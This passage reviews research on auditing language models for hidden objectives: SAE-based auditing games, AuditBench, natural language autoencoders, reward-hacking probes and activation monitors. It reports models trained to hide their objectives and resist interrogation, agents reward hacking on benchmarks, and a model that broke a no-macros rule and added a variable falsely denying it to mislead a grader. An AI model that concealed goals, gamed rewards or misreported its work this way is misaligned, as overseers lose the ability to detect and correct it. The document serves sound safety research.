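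Team 3 prefilled hundreds of answers with the start of a private note about what the model should not mention. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found an invented document by searching for the name of a fictional person, which happened to appear in several places. Marks and colleagues consider this way of finding the document an accident of their set-up.

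Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, and noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd habit directly, which it could have done in many cases with access to the training data.

### How much did the SAEs contribute?

Team 1's fast time is weak evidence that SAEs are effective, because the team was created only after its researcher had already succeeded. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, but when one member solved the task on the first morning, before most of the others were awake, they moved that person into a separate team. The remaining SAE users needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. With only four teams, which differed in size and background, the experiment can't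 show whether SAEs make investigators faster.

An ordinary text search could also have replaced team 1's SAE. Marks and colleagues used a small language model, separate from the audited model, to rank the training documents by similarity in meaning to the team's sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The SAE may therefore have picked up a similarity in topic rather than knowledge the model concealed.

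The SAEs did better than text search where the topics differed. When the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with inappropriate chocolate, text search usually failed to find the documents, but SAE features could still lead to them. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Of the 83 features active there more than 90% of the time, two were for errors in reward models. Information related to the objective therefore seems to be present even in unrelated conversations.

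It is less clear whether these features drive the behaviour. Strong steering with them changed how likely the model was to show its habits, but strengthening some features made the corresponding habits less likely. The researchers didn't know why, and an effect in the wrong direction isn't enough evidence to call these features drives.

Behavioural methods extracted some information from the model even though it had been trained in concealment. When team 3 started the model's answers with one of its prefilled openings, 11% of them mentioned reward models or the training that uses them. The model revealed the errors in 1.2% of cases when the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue texts that described the assistant from outside. But it also revealed them in 2.4% of texts that it wrote with no prompt, probably because it had recently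 been trained on documents that described them explicitly.

The training data helped the investigators most. All three successful teams solved the task by finding the invented documents in it. The SAE results also depended on these documents, because they showed what the features meant.

### A public copy

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. They trained it on the same invented documents, then applied DPO to pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The copy also learned to exploit errors they had held out of training. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

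After the researchers trained the copy against a Claude model acting as an interrogator, its confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Having it write the user's side of a conversation or describe the assistant from outside no longer worked either. So the success of behavioural methods on the original model doesn't mean they work on hidden objectives in general.

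The researchers then applied an existing SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of the 20 most active features at the start of the assistant's turn was active when the model exploited very different errors, for example by quoting a country's population or recommending films. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the habits share a mechanism. But in the original Llama, it was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues reported no intervention on the feature and ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether it would have helped an investigator who didn't already know the answer.

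An independent researcher used the public model to look for signs of concealment itself. The data contained 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. The researcher averaged the activations over each answer and compared the strength of 65,536 SAE features. After a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, 43 features separated concealment from confession.

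This is weak evidence of a concealment mechanism, because the two kinds of answer also use different words. One feature responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question. A feature for polite evasion would pass the same test. When the researcher ran the same answers through the original Llama, which has no hidden objective, the difference in the praise feature was about half as large as in the trained model. Another feature differed between the two kinds of answer only in the trained model, which makes it a better candidate, but the researcher didn't test any of the features by intervention.

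### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to someone. The researchers implanted each model's behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents, and trained the model not to confess using one of two methods.

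A language-model agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It submitted up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in about 37% of runs with conversation alone and in over 50% with the best tools. Those tools used another language model to write many different prompts, from which the audited model produced either the user's messages or a continuation of plain text.

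One of the audited models, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An investigator who didn't mention Anthropic would never see the difference. The agent had the model write user messages, and in some of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic. When the agent sent these messages back to the model, it responded with unusual praise.

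Tools that read activations helped less overall. The best was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models with behaviours implanted by training on documents, it beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and it raised the success rate for identifying opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But its answers were sometimes too vague or unreliable to be useful. SAEs helped less, though in one case features for AI governance led the agent towards the right behaviour.

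The researchers also tested, without involving the agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's verdict. The agent would use a good tool five or ten times and then return to ordinary conversation, or it would follow a false lead. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. A probe or SAE that can surface the right evidence may therefore still not improve an audit.

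The success rates are also generous, because wrong guesses are not penalised. Ten independent guesses, each with a 4.5% chance of being right, would include a correct one 37% of the time. The agent did better than that on obvious behaviours and worse on subtle ones. An agent that guessed without access to the model would be a useful baseline.

### Turning activations into text

With an SAE, someone still has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces a vector ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible. The researchers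 measure its success by

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions. This reward does not require the texts to be true or even readable. Both parts therefore start as copies of the model under study and first train on summaries written by Claude, which teaches the verbaliser a readable style. To check whether the texts carried information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to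 be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They then had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. By talking to the model and reading an NLA's output, the agent could identify the cause of the model's habits without seeing the model's training data. This had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's text linked the behaviour to known biases of reward models.

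NLAs also improved the agent's success rate when it could search all the training data. They didn't help when it could search only the pretraining data, because the agent usually found the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". SAEs trained on general text didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

The audit wasn't fully independent of the training data. The NLA's training used no invented documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from them. It might have added information about reward models that the activation didn't contain, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could make such inferences. They also knew from earlier work which layer to use, whereas an investigator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't. NLAs at a later layer produced descriptions of specific habits but not of reward models.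 The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the previous rules undervalued.

The best-known error of NLAs is confabulation. Their output often includes false claims about the text that the model has just read, and further training didn't reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean history, one NLA's output named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

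The researchers found these patterns by comparing each claim with the passage. They can't check claims about a model's goals this way, so we don't know whether the patterns hold for those claims. NLAs also take a lot of compute, since they generate about 500 tokens for each activation vector.

### A signal that accompanies cheating

A narrower approach is to look for one kind of unwanted behaviour, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut that the designers didn't intend, like copying the answer key. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the task. It tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for agents. Reward hacking here includes reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a remembered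 solution, so a high rate doesn't mean that the models were constantly breaking into other systems.

The researchers computed a difference vector from simple, artificial code examples and built probes to detect the signal. The probes caught cases that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed, and they worked on data very different from their training data.

To find out what the signal means, Goodfire looked for internet passages that strongly activated it. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a program that hid information in images to do well at its task. The model is only reading about cheating in these passages, so the signal seems to represent the idea of gaming a measure, whoever is doing it.

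This supports the claim that models recognise reward hacking, but it doesn't show that they have a goal of getting reward. A model that deliberately seeks reward and one that has only learned a particular shortcut could both recognise what they are doing. Stronger evidence of a goal would be a signal that appears before an opportunity to cheat and predicts whether the model will take it. Steering along the signal's direction should then change the choice without making the model worse at the task.

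Recognizing cheating may be enough for a monitor that stops it as it happens. The same monitor could miss a hidden objective, such as favoring one company's products, if the model pursues it by permitted means.

### How far can monitors be relied on?

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team previously aimed mainly at a complete account of how networks work. One reason for the change is that monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

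Lindsey says the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. NLAs probably could not do this job alone, because they confabulate and because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run them on every token during a large model's reinforcement learning, though probes and SAEs might require little enough compute. The British government's AI Security Institute writes in a December 2026 technical primer that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

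### From implanted goals to learned ones

Goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. The model in the auditing game was trained on documents that explicitly stated the key information. A goal that develops gradually from many rewarded actions may not be described in any document, so a text search would find nothing and an SAE feature might have no obvious label. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their game may have been unrealistically easy for teams that had the training data.

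AuditBench provides some evidence for this concern. Behaviours implanted through documents were much easier to find than those implanted through example conversations, and the type of training against confession also affected how easy they were to find. If success depends this much on how researchers implant a behaviour, investigators can't assume the same success rates for goals that nobody implanted. However, ordinary training might produce goals that a model doesn't try to hide, which would be easier to find.

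One example from a real audit involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA texts repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. The NLA texts thus helped explain an unplanned behaviour, though the behaviour was an error and not a goal.

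Another case is closer to a concealed aim. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The NLA texts described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's written output never mentioned. Anyone can see that the statement is false, but there is no known right answer to check the explanation against.

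False alarms also matter more in ordinary models. Suppose, hypothetically, that a method detects a hidden objective in half of the models that have one and falsely reports a hidden objective in 10% of the models that don't. If one model in 100 has a hidden objective, only about 5% of the method's reports will be correct. Tests can measure the false alarm rate only if they include models with no implanted goal.

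### One hidden goal or 52?

None of these tests requires investigators to count or rank several independent implanted goals. Each AuditBench model has one implanted behaviour, and the model in the auditing game has one implanted objective that leads to many behaviours.

Even so, the number of goals an investigator counts could depend on the tool. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit, SAEs revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of biases in reward models. NLAs helped the agent connect the habits to that idea but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. An investigator using SAEs might therefore report dozens of small goals, while one using an NLA might report a single goal. The test with news articles favours the single goal, because it predicts how the model will respond to an error it has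 only just read about, which a list of 52 habits does not.

To test whether investigators can count a model's goals, researchers could implant between zero and three goals in each model and deduct points for reported goals that nobody implanted. To test whether investigators can rank the goals, researchers could create conflicts between them and measure the indifference points before the investigation begins. The existing model has one such conflict, between helping a sick user and not recommending a doctor. Researchers could make the user's symptoms more serious until the model recommends a doctor, then ask investigators to predict that point from the model's activations.
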